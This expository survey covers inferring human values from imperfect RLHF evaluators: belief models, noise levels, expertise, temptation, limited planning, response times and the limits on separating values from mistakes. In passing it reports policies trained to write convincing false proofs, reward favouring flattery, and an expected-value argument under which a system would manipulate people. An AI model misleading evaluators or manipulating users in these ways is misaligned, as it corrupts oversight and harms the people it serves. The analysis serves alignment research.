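| Clear but false | Clear and correct | 1 | 3 |
| Unclear but correct | Unclear and false | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear and false | Unclear and false | 0 | 0 |

Standard RLHF treats the judgements as accurate. It learns that clarity is worth 3 and correctness nothing, although the evaluator cares about correctness twice as much as clarity. On a hard problem, a model might be able to produce only an unclear correct proof or a clear false one. At β = 1, the evaluator picks the false proof 95% of the time. Training the model to write such proofs lowers true return by 1 and raises judged return by 3. Overestimation rises from 0 to 2 and underestimation falls from 2 to 0. These changes total 4, as the equation above requires.

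Now suppose the developer knows how this evaluator forms beliefs. A judgement of 3 for a clear proof means that the two weights add up to 3, because the evaluator thinks both features are present. Judgements of unclear proofs give no further information about the weights, because the evaluator thinks both features are absent. The developer therefore cannot determine the individual weights. Weights of 2 and 1 fit the judgements, but so do 0 and 3, or −1 and 4. A model trained on the last pair would get a higher reward for a clear proof if the proof were false.

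More proofs of these four kinds won't help, but adding one clear proof with a blatant mistake will. Suppose the evaluator recognises that it is false and judges it at 1. They believe that only clarity is present, so clarity must be worth 1 and correctness the remaining 2. The developer can now work out that the earlier clear but false proof was worth 1, even though the evaluator judged it at 3.

If the evaluator only compares proofs, the developer also needs an unclear proof as a reference point. At β = 1, the evaluator picks a proof they think is clear and correct over the recognised fake about 88% of the time, which gives a difference of 2 for correctness. They pick the recognised fake over an unclear proof 73% of the time, which gives a difference of 1 for clarity.

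Lang and Forré make a similar point with examples about vulnerabilities in code. In both cases, the developer benefits when evaluators' mistakes don't follow one fixed pattern. An evaluator can be wrong about most proofs and still reveal their values, as long as their belief that a proof is correct sometimes varies independently of how clear the proof is.

The evaluator doesn't have to be certain either. Suppose they read two clear proofs and think the first is 90% likely to be correct and the second only 60% likely, because one of its steps looks doubtful. They judge the proofs at 2.8 and 2.2. The judgement is 0.6 lower when the probability is 0.3 lower, so correctness is worth 2.

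The developer has to know what the evaluator believed. Suppose the evaluator misses the blatant mistake and scores that proof 3, while the developer assumes the evaluator caught it. The developer will conclude that clarity is worth 3 and correctness is worth nothing. Standard RLHF gives the same wrong answer because it in effect assumes that the evaluator was right about everything.

### Ambiguity and completeness

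The general test uses two maps. Let Λ turn a list of weights into the true return of every behaviour, and let E turn the same weights into the judged return of everything the evaluator sees. A change in the weights is invisible if E turns it into zero, since every judgement then stays the same. The ambiguity is the set of changes in true return that invisible changes in the weights can cause. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when this set contains only zero, or in symbols, when

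E v = 0 implies Λ v = 0

for every possible change v in the weights. Judgements then determine the return of every behaviour, given enough data and a correct belief model.

In the first version of the proof example, adding 1 to the weight on correctness and subtracting 1 from the weight on clarity does not change the evaluator's judgements. But it raises the return of an unclear correct proof by 1 and lowers that of a clear false proof by 1, so the model is incomplete. If the evaluator recognises a clear proof as false, the same change would alter that judgement, and the model becomes complete. When the features are states, the same definition gives the earlier formula for ambiguity.

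Completeness depends on whether the developer can determine the returns, not the individual weights. If every clear proof were correct and every unclear one false, the developer couldn't separate the two weights but wouldn't need to, because their sum would give the right return for every proof. This only helps while clarity and correctness go together. A model trained to produce clear proofs is quite likely to produce some that are clear but false, so the set of possible behaviours has to include those from the start.

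A complete model can still be too close to incomplete to use. Suppose the evaluator thinks two clear proofs are 90% and 89% likely to be correct. The judgements are 2.80 and 2.78, and the difference of 0.02 again implies that correctness is worth 2. But if the developer's estimate of that difference is off by 0.02 in either direction, the weight on correctness could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The same problem limits the result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that small mistakes about beliefs cause only small mistakes about returns, because the bound depends on a matrix inverse that grows without limit as the beliefs approach an ambiguous pattern.

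### When an approximate model is enough

No developer will know an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré ask for a weaker condition, called covering. The developer's belief model covers the evaluator's if, for any values the evaluator might have, some set of weights on the developer's features would reproduce both the true return of every behaviour and every judged return. The developer's features can therefore differ from the evaluator's.

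If the developer's model covers the evaluator's and is complete, the developer will infer the correct returns. Covering guarantees that some weights in the developer's model reproduce both the judgements and the true returns. The developer may find different weights that also reproduce the judgements. The difference between the two sets of weights is then invisible, and in a complete model an invisible difference never affects a return, so both sets give the true returns.

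The developer can easily achieve covering by adding features, but each extra feature makes completeness harder to achieve. Suppose the developer isn't sure whether the evaluator likes short proofs, and adds brevity to the model. The larger model still covers the evaluator's, since brevity can have a weight of zero. But if every clear proof in the data is short and every unclear one is long, the developer can't tell from the judgements whether the evaluator values clarity or brevity. To distinguish the two, the data must also include clear long proofs or unclear short ones.

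Covering can also fail when the list of features looks reasonable. Suppose the developer replaces correctness with two features, freedom from arithmetic mistakes and freedom from logical gaps. The evaluator gives no credit for a proof that has either fault, so both features must have a weight of zero. A positive weight would give credit to a proof with only one of the faults. But with both weights at zero, a fully correct proof gets no credit either. A weighted sum can't express a value that depends on all the features being present at once unless their combination is itself a feature.

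### Building belief models from foundation models

Writing a suitable list of features by hand seems hopeless for most real work. Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, to construct belief models that cover the evaluator's own. These networks turn text or code into long lists of internal numbers. If the properties people care about are weighted sums of those numbers, the networks can supply the features without anyone naming them.

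The network would have to represent both what is true of each proof and what the evaluator would believe about it. The developer would use the predicted beliefs to fit weights to human judgements, then apply those weights to the network's own assessment of new proofs. For a polished false proof, the network might detect the false step but predict that the evaluator will believe the proof. The evaluator's high rating would then be evidence that they value correctness, not that this proof is good.

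This could help evaluators who lack expertise or reasoning capacity as much as those who lack information, which is the main attraction of treating the limits alike. But it depends on some strong assumptions. If the network can't spot the false step either, its assessment matches the evaluator's mistake and the correction disappears. If the network overestimates people's ability to spot errors, the developer will underestimate how much people care about correctness. Completeness also requires at least 10,000 suitably different examples for a network with 10,000 internal numbers that can all vary independently, even if the judgements contain no noise.

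The proposal is untested, and Lang and Forré describe it as preliminary. Their 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* concludes that modelling human beliefs can improve value learning, but its support for this is mathematical. The nearest experiments are the simulated software installations described earlier, where the researchers knew the evaluator's belief exactly and didn't have to estimate it.

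Proof grading would make a reasonable first test with real people. Researchers could plant errors of varying difficulty, ask novices to compare the proofs, and separately ask which ones they think are correct. A language model would have to predict those beliefs for proofs it hadn't seen the novices judge. The researchers could then infer the novices' weights and use them to rank proofs that had fooled the novices. If the novices agreed with the new ranking once an expert had shown them the errors, that would be evidence for the method. If they didn't, the predicted beliefs could be wrong, or the method could be wrong to assume that the novices were judging by their values.

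## Models of noisy choice, limited planning and response time

Suppose an evaluator compares two programs and picks the one with a security hole. A belief model attributes the mistake to a false belief that the program is secure, but doesn't explain how the evaluator came to believe it. Other models describe the process that leads to the choice, and each places the error at a different point in that process. In a noise model, the evaluator knows which program is better but chooses the other by mistake. In a model of limited planning, the evaluator stops tracing what the program does before reaching the hole. In a model of evidence accumulation, the evaluator decides before gathering enough evidence.

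### One noise level or several

The simplest approach represents every limit with β, the inverse temperature in the standard choice formula. A tired, rushed or unqualified evaluator gets a low β. Many researchers set β to 1 for everyone. This is harmless with unlimited comparisons from one evaluator, but when there are few comparisons, β determines how much weight the developer gives each answer.

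When two options differ in value by 1, the formula gives the evaluator a 27% chance of picking the worse one if β is 1, but a 0.7% chance if β is 5. A developer who assumes β is 5 will therefore take such a mistake as strong evidence that the chosen option was better. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the evaluator never makes mistakes, the true values remain among the best-fitting ones at any β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who are unsure of β to guess low.

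Researchers can measure β with a calibration test. They give a person an invented set of values, such as points for squares of different colours, and the person gives feedback as if those values were their own. The researchers then find the β that makes this feedback most probable. In simulated grid worlds, a learner that estimated β from 20 calibration answers inferred rewards about as well as one that knew the true β.

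Ghosal and colleagues fitted a separate β for each type of feedback, including comparisons and demonstrations, rather than studying differences between evaluators. When people err often, comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, because a person comparing two well-chosen options has fewer ways to give an uninformative answer. In a study with seven people, awkward controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β helped the researchers learn more from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly.

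The same test could estimate a separate β for each evaluator, but results from seven people in a grid world provide little evidence of how well it would work for long documents. The evaluators would also have to judge by assigned values, which is much harder with legal advice than with coloured squares.

Fitting β helps with some systematic mistakes more than others. In simulations, it helped when people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were optimists who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A learner given the exact bias often did much better than one that only fitted β.

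### Experts in one subject

The same person can judge answers about statistics reliably but answers about tax law poorly. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) therefore lets β depend on both the evaluator and the comparison. Each simulated evaluator specialises in a region of possible robot behaviour, where β is highest, and β falls along a bell curve outside that region.

They used four such evaluators to train one simulated robot to balance a pole and another to walk. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

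| Who answers, and what they compare | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random evaluator | 396 | 259 |
| The most expert evaluator | 756 | 890 |
| The most expert evaluator, similar clips | 580 | 950 |
| The most expert evaluator, similar clips whose ranking is uncertain | 794 | 939 |

Choosing the right evaluator made a large difference to walking. The balancing scores varied too much between runs for five runs to establish the gain there, with standard deviations above 300 in the first two rows.

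The researchers favoured similar clips because there may be no evaluator with the expertise to compare clips from two specialisms. RLHF for language models avoids much of this problem because it usually compares answers to the same prompt. But a single answer that combines medical and legal advice could still fall outside every evaluator's expertise.

The algorithm had access to each simulated evaluator's β, which a developer working with people would have to estimate. Daniels-Koch and Freedman found this difficult in preliminary work. They suggest measuring how much a person's answers vary across similar questions, but this would miss someone who makes the same mistake every time.

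Treating a lack of expertise as noise also fails to explain evaluators who do worse than chance. Because β is never negative in this model, even the least expert evaluator should do no worse than guessing, but evaluators in one of the reading runs by Wen and colleagues did worse. A negative β would fit these results, but it would describe people who prefer wrong answers and would wrongly reverse their verdicts on easy questions.

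### An evaluator who knows every value

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, observe that the Boltzmann model does not respect bounded rationality, because a person would need perfect estimates of value to follow it perfectly. The model assumes that the evaluator knows the exact returns of A and B and makes random errors only when choosing between them. But if A and B are programs of 10,000 lines each, working out their returns is nearly all of the evaluator's work.

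The Boltzmann formula can still describe an evaluator who estimates returns badly, but only if the errors have the same typical size for every option and favour neither side. Suppose an evaluator misjudges each return by a random amount and picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the choices match the formula exactly. The condition fails if evaluators misjudge long proofs more than short ones, or overrate polished false proofs more than clumsy ones.

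Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a person whose estimates of each option's value improve, such as a film viewer who gradually discovers a taste for thrillers. This person follows the Boltzmann formula but uses current estimates in place of true values. If the estimates approach the true values fast enough, an observer can recover those values, up to a constant, by counting how often the person picks each option.

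If the observer knows only that the person makes good choices in the long run, the choices reveal much less. Someone who watches nothing but thrillers may dislike every other genre or may like all genres equally. The observer learns only that the person likes no other genre more than thrillers.

The more hopeful result depends on people learning how their choices turned out. Film viewers do, but an evaluator who approves a program with a security flaw may never hear about it.

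### Temptation and false beliefs

The specific cause of an error can change what a choice reveals about a person's values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict the smoking accurately and still be wrong about what the person values.

In their own model, people can have false beliefs and can discount the future hyperbolically. A reward that arrives after a delay d counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its value, where k is the strength of the discounting. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, beats $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person will change their mind and take the $100. Naive people don't foresee this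 change, while sophisticated people do and may take steps to avoid the temptation.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. If Alice had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a branch closer to where she started. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she values the café enough to set out for it but not enough to resist the shop.

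In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and this rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. A probability only slightly above one half seems right after three meals.

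The researchers also asked 120 people to rate explanations for the two routes. Participants had already seen evidence that the person liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above explanations such as a wish for variety. This suggests that the model roughly matches how people reason about others. But Alice and Beth are fictional, so the experiment can't show that the model recovers what a real person values.

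Users who rate AI answers may face a similar temptation. Flattery pleases them immediately, while blunt advice may take weeks to help, so immediate ratings could favour flattery. A developer could test this by asking users to rate the same answers immediately and again a month later.

### Planning part of the way

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planners with limited effort. The planner explores possible future states, usually the most promising first, until it reaches a randomly drawn limit. It then carries out the partial plan and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

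In the simplest version, the planner has a fixed chance of giving up after each state. An evaluator who reads a program one function at a time, with a 10% chance of stopping after each, would reach the twentieth function only 14% of the time. They would usually miss a security hole there, however serious, whereas under the noise model a more serious flaw is always easier to catch.

One of the paper's examples shows how a failed plan can reveal a goal. A character in a maze wants either a red gem or a blue one. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, although it needed to collect two other keys first, and it gets stuck. Suppose an observer starts with four equally likely explanations. The chances here are illustrative:

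| Goal | Planning | Chance of opening that door | Probability of the explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue gem | Short | 0.80 | 80% |
| Blue gem | Long | 0.05 | 5% |
| Red gem | Short | 0.10 | 10% |
| Red gem | Long | 0.05 | 5% |

The observer multiplies each starting probability of 0.25 by the corresponding chance of the move, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. The character now has an 85% probability of wanting the blue gem and a 90% probability of being a short-sighted planner. An observer who assumed that everyone plans far ahead would have learned nothing about the goal, because a character who plans far ahead is equally unlikely to make this move whichever gem they want.

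Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm tracks many possible goals and plans for a character at once. It extends a plan only when the character's next move goes beyond it, and it gives more weight to plans that match what the character does. When too few plans still fit, it drops those that fit poorly and proposes new goals and plans. It outperformed a standard method that treats people as noisy optimisers, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

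In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas infer a person's reasoning budget from their behaviour. They assume that the person runs a step-by-step reasoning procedure and stops after an unknown number of steps. A single run of the procedure gives its answer at every possible stopping point, so checking which ones fit the person's behaviour takes little computation. Their tests included chess moves and descriptions produced by humans. The method predicted behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets tracked the chess players' skill.

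These models learn from what people do over several steps, but an evaluator usually gives only a verdict. That verdict could reflect a short search, a false belief or different values. A log of the files the evaluator opened and the tests they ran would be more informative.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A clip may end before the consequences of an action appear, so the evaluator has to plan on the AI system's behalf, imagining what it will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one who sometimes swerves. In the paper's model, the evaluator judges each action by how well things would go if the agent had the abilities the evaluator thinks it has.

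Training can be less effective when evaluators are wrong about an agent's abilities. The researchers trained simulated agents using simulated evaluators, varying how often the agents acted randomly and how often the evaluators assumed they did. When the agent never acted randomly, the average return was 7.92 with evaluators who knew this and 3.47 with evaluators who thought it acted randomly half the time. When the agent did act randomly half the time, the average return was −7.36 with evaluators who knew this and −8.45 with evaluators who thought it never did.

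At three of the four rates of random action, the agent did best when evaluators assumed the correct rate. But the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time did better when evaluators assumed it never acted randomly.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real people's preferences. They recruited 259 participants and, after attention checks, analysed 46 in each of three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw neither video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same path, one faster and the other more cautious.

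People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Since the videos may have affected which answers people felt sure about, part of the difference could come from this selection. A crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. According to a GPT-4 analysis of written comments, participants who had seen the crash described the car's skills as less safe. This supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out a general increase in caution.

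If the explanation is right, two evaluators with the same values can disagree about the same clips without either being careless. A standard reward model would treat their different expectations as different values. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour before asking for comparisons. They warn that selected highlights would manipulate evaluators rather than inform them.

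### Deciding when the evidence is enough

In the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a person adds up noisy evidence about two options over time. They choose as soon as the running total reaches one of two thresholds, one for each option. The drift v is the average speed at which the total moves towards the better option. The threshold a is the distance the total has to move before the person chooses.

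With noise of unit size and no initial leaning,

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The first line is the standard choice formula, with 2av in place of β times the difference in value. A low β can therefore mean that the evaluator takes in evidence slowly or that they stop early.

Suppose one evaluator has a drift of 1 and a threshold of 1, and another has a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 2. Both pick the better option 88% of the time, but the first takes 0.76 units of time on average and the second takes 3.05, four times as long. A developer could not learn from their choices alone that the first finds the comparison easy and decides on little evidence, while the second finds it hard and waits for more.

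Response times can distinguish the two evaluators. If each choice scores +1 for the better option and −1 for the worse one, the average score is tanh(av). Dividing the average score by the mean response time gives v/a, which is 1 for the first evaluator and 0.25 for the second. The log odds of choosing the better option are 2av, which is 2 for both. Multiplying half the log odds, av, by v/a gives v², so the two drifts are 1 and 0.5.

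### Using response times to learn preferences

Shen Li and colleagues applied this ratio to preference learning in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). If a person's threshold stays the same, dividing the average choice by the average time measures how strong each preference is, up to a common scale. In simulations with three existing data sets, learning preferences from choices and response times was faster than learning from choices alone. Ayush Sawarni and colleagues extended the approach to more flexible reward models in 2025 and tested it on preferences between images.

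Response times help most when preferences are strong. From choices alone, a developer needs hundreds of comparisons to tell whether people choose A 99% or 99.9% of the time. In the drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 1, the average response time falls by about a third, from 0.43 at 99% to 0.29 at 99.9%.

Haste also shows in response times. When two options are equally good, the mean decision time is a², where a is the decision threshold. Someone with a threshold of 0.5 takes on average a sixteenth as long as someone with a threshold of 2, though both choose at random.

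Choices and response times may not be enough to distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that is hard to detect. In a drift-diffusion model, the drift depends on both how much better one option is and how easily the evaluator can detect the difference. A small, obvious difference between two summaries can therefore produce the same drift as a large, well-hidden difference between two programs. If the threshold is also the same, the choices and response times will match. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would still need to know how hard the programs were to judge.

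Real response times also include reading. If the first evaluator reads for 2 units of time before weighing the evidence, the total response time is 2.76. A developer who forgot to subtract the reading time would estimate a drift of 0.53 and a threshold of 1.9, and would mistake this quick evaluator for the slow, patient one. When AI answers are long, reading may take up most of the recorded time, and reading time depends on both the answers and the reader.

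### Rotated bars

Xing looked for the same signals in an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the bars was known, and it ranged from 0 for a tie to 3 for the easiest choices.

Sensitivity to the gap varied sixfold between participants. The fitted curves imply that, with a gap of 1, the least sensitive participant was right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Evaluators who differ this much and judge different pairs could produce the uneven attention multipliers in Xing's model.

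The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. A single response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, but a developer would still need at least 29 response times to gain one bit.

Participants also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step in the true gap. Xing notes that the direction of causation is unclear, because people may look longer at an option they are already leaning towards.

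Xing acknowledges that these perceptual judgements differ from RLHF annotations. He also argues that response time lets a developer distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that evaluators failed to see. The experiment doesn't test this, because a large gap between the bars was always easy to see, so a slow response usually meant a small gap. When evaluators compare two programs, a slow response could also mean that the important difference was hard to find in the code.

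### Matching the model to the limit

The right model depends on the cause of the error, and each model needs data that a standard set of comparisons doesn't contain:

| Cause of the error | Suitable model | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips | One β per evaluator | Test comparisons with known answers |
| Non-experts who guess | One β per evaluator and topic | Test comparisons in every topic |
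| Non-experts who fall for a false answer | Belief model | What evaluators think is true of each answer |
| Too little time | Drift-diffusion or limited search | Decision times, with and without a deadline |
| Too little reasoning capacity | Inference budget | Steps taken on problems of varying depth |
| Benefits that arrive late | Hyperbolic discounting | Ratings at different delays |
| Wrong expectations of the agent | Beliefs about the agent's ability | What evaluators expect it to do next |

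Decision times are probably the easiest data to add. Xing says that annotation platforms typically record them already and could release them. Recording each evaluator's steps would require new software, and asking evaluators what they believe would take time they may not have.

Test comparisons are harder to supply where they matter most. A developer can measure an evaluator's β, search budget or response times on programs with known bugs, but then has to assume that the results hold for programs with undiscovered bugs, which are likely to be deeper. An evaluator who reliably checks five functions would score almost perfectly on a test with shallow bugs but miss nearly every bug in the twentieth function.

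## Whether an evaluator's values can be told apart from their mistakes

Developers can use noise levels, search budgets and response times only after assuming how evaluators make mistakes. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano argued that no amount of data on behaviour is enough to learn people's mistakes from their choices, although doing so would be better than assuming them.

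Christiano made the problem as easy as he could. He imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The developer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought nobody knew how to do this, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

A perfect prediction of an evaluator's behaviour includes their mistakes, so a system that copied the table of verdicts would approve the same flawed programs. To build a system that does better than the evaluator, the developer has to decide which verdicts to keep, but the table doesn't show which ones are wrong. Researchers usually judge a machine learning model by how accurately it predicts, but a sensible account of someone's errors and an absurd one can predict exactly the same behaviour.

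Christiano thought a simple error model was roughly right for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational. He doubted that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Four explanations for one approval

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a theorem about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

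Suppose an evaluator compares a sound program with a flawed one and approves the flawed one. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of the sound program | Value of the flawed program | How the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 1 | 0 | Picks the tidier program, thinking it works |
| Rational | 0 | 1 | Picks the program with the higher value |
| Anti-rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the program with the lower value |
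| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks the flawed program whatever the values are |

Observing more choices doesn't separate the evaluator's values from their mistakes. Suppose an evaluator who approved a program with a hidden flaw also rejects one that crashes on screen. The evaluator could be rational, disliking visible crashes and liking hidden flaws, or anti-rational, with the opposite values. The evaluator could also be indifferent, in which case the observer adds the new choice to the list of things this person does.

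Armstrong and Mindermann show that the last three explanations fit any behaviour. The rational version assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so the person never makes a mistake. In fact, any values fit any behaviour, because the planner could produce the observed behaviour whatever the values are.

An AI system that acts on the wrong explanation can do great harm. If the values of two programs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, always choosing the sound one risks a loss of 2, while tossing a coin risks an average loss of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one without further assumptions.

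A system that can influence people may also have an incentive to manipulate them if it can't tell their values from their mistakes. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to the theory that people's behaviour after manipulation reflects their real values. If satisfying those apparent values would be worth 1,000 on that theory, and manipulation is worth nothing on every other theory, manipulation has an expected value of 10. The system would then choose it over honest help worth 5.

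This problem is deeper than the ambiguity that remains when a developer knows an evaluator's beliefs, because well-chosen examples can sometimes remove that ambiguity. It is also more general than Xing's result about unequal attention, because here the developer doesn't know what form the errors take.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the anti-rational evaluator by preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually deal with explanations that seem far-fetched. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

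A computer can reproduce the evaluator's behaviour by running a planner on a reward function, so any pair that fits the behaviour also describes it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three odd explanations are barely longer than that description, because each adds only a short instruction to it, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing this".

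Suppose the behaviour takes a million bits to describe, and converting between behaviour and explanation takes 100 bits in either direction. Every explanation is then at least 999,900 bits long, while the odd ones are at most 1,000,100 bits long. A realistic explanation would also have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

Reversing an evaluator's values requires an even smaller change to the true explanation. The reversed explanation puts a minus sign in front of the values and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever values it receives. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same and the complexity hardly changes. We therefore can't even use simplicity to tell whether an evaluator likes secure programs or hates them.

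These results hold for programming languages in which the conversions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. The further claim that the true explanation is more complex than the odd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what counts as irrational and sometimes change their minds about it. But simplicity would be a poor guide even if the conjecture were false. Simplicity priors usually halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a gap of 100 bits would be decisive. Choosing a different programming language could reverse that gap.

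People nevertheless judge each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like, which they call normative assumptions. A developer can use such assumptions too, since the theorem only rules out inferring values without them. The practical question is which assumptions are safe to make about evaluators who lack time, expertise or reasoning capacity.

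### Two assumptions in a simulated maze

One way to tell values apart from mistakes is to assume that people are at least close to competent. Another is to learn what mistakes people make when the developer already knows their goals, then assume they make similar mistakes when their goals are unknown. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested both approaches with simulated people moving through small grid worlds.

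There were twelve kinds of simulated person, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, with and without random errors. A neural network learned to predict each person's moves from a map and a set of rewards. The first three learners in the table below trained the network beforehand, then kept it fixed and adjusted the unknown rewards until its predictions matched the person's moves. The last two adjusted the network and the rewards together. The researchers then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards:

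| What the learner assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67.0% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| People have the same biases as on tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| People are close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how close to optimal people are | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem, since predicting moves more accurately did not lead to inferring values more accurately. The learner with no assumption about competence was the best at predicting moves in new mazes but earned almost nothing. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the learner that started from the assumption of near-optimality.

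Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network lost more reward than learning the biases gained. Their results support this for people who don't make random errors. When learning from an optimal person, an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known goals recovered 86.9%. But with a Boltzmann-rational person, who does make random errors, the exact planner recovered only 8.7% and the network recovered 91.4%.

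The network dates from 2016, and a developer today could use a language model to predict evaluators' verdicts much more accurately. That would reduce the approximation error but not remove the need for an assumption. Newer theory also needs assumptions. Lang and Forré's 2025 method requires a model of what evaluators believe, and the 2026 work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues requires that people's estimates of value improve fast enough.

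### Where people are competent

The assumption that evaluators are competent is easiest to defend for those who lack time, because the developer can give them longer on a sample of comparisons and trust the verdicts they reach then. If an evaluator approves a program after ten minutes but rejects it after two hours, the developer can reasonably treat the later verdict as closer to the evaluator's values.

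When evaluators lack expertise in a field, the developer can trust their verdicts in their own field and assume that they would apply the same values in the unfamiliar one. A nurse who rejects an answer about wound care because it leaves out a serious risk would presumably object to the same kind of omission in an answer about chemotherapy. But an unfamiliar field can involve trade-offs she has never had to consider, such as how much extra nausea a slightly better chance of survival is worth.

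Mistakes caused by limited reasoning capacity are harder to tell apart from values, because the developer can trust people's judgments only on small problems. An engineer's verdicts on simple designs may show that they value low cost and reliability, but may not show how they would trade one against the other in a large system, where a failure in one part could spread to a hundred others.

The assumption can also fail in the cases that matter most. It would imply that the evaluators who did worse than chance in the experiment by Wen and colleagues preferred false answers.

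### Where the right answer is known

To learn evaluators' biases from known goals, a developer needs tasks where they know which verdict an evaluator with those goals should give. The method also works only if people make similar mistakes on other tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

When evaluators are short of time, developers can fairly easily create tasks with known answers to identify their mistakes. They can collect a hurried verdict on a document, then have someone settle the question without a deadline. The hurried mistakes will probably resemble those evaluators make on similar documents. They are less certain to resemble mistakes in judging the record of an AI agent's month of work, if nobody has time to read the whole record even once. The developer would then have to extrapolate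 from shorter records, which evaluators may skim less.

When evaluators lack expertise, specialists can supply the correct verdicts if they agree with one another. A developer could pay specialists to label 500 answers, use those labels to learn how novices err, and then correct the novices' verdicts on 50,000 more. But training the policy changes which mistakes matter. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved a far larger share of the wrong answers after RLHF than before it, on the same questions. A correction learned from the earlier answers would have been too small, so the developer would need new specialist labels as the model changed.

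Known answers are scarcest for errors caused by limited reasoning capacity, since by definition even qualified people with ample time get these problems wrong. Answers can still come from a chess engine, a machine-checked proof or a flaw that the developer planted, though planted flaws are limited to those somebody could think of. How much these answers reveal about harder problems depends on how errors grow with difficulty. Suppose evaluators get 81% of four-step problems right. If they have a 5% chance of losing track at each step, they will follow 36% of twenty-step problems to the end. If they also can't hold more than seven steps in mind, they will follow none. Their results on the four-step problems would be the same in both cases.

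### Evidence other than choices

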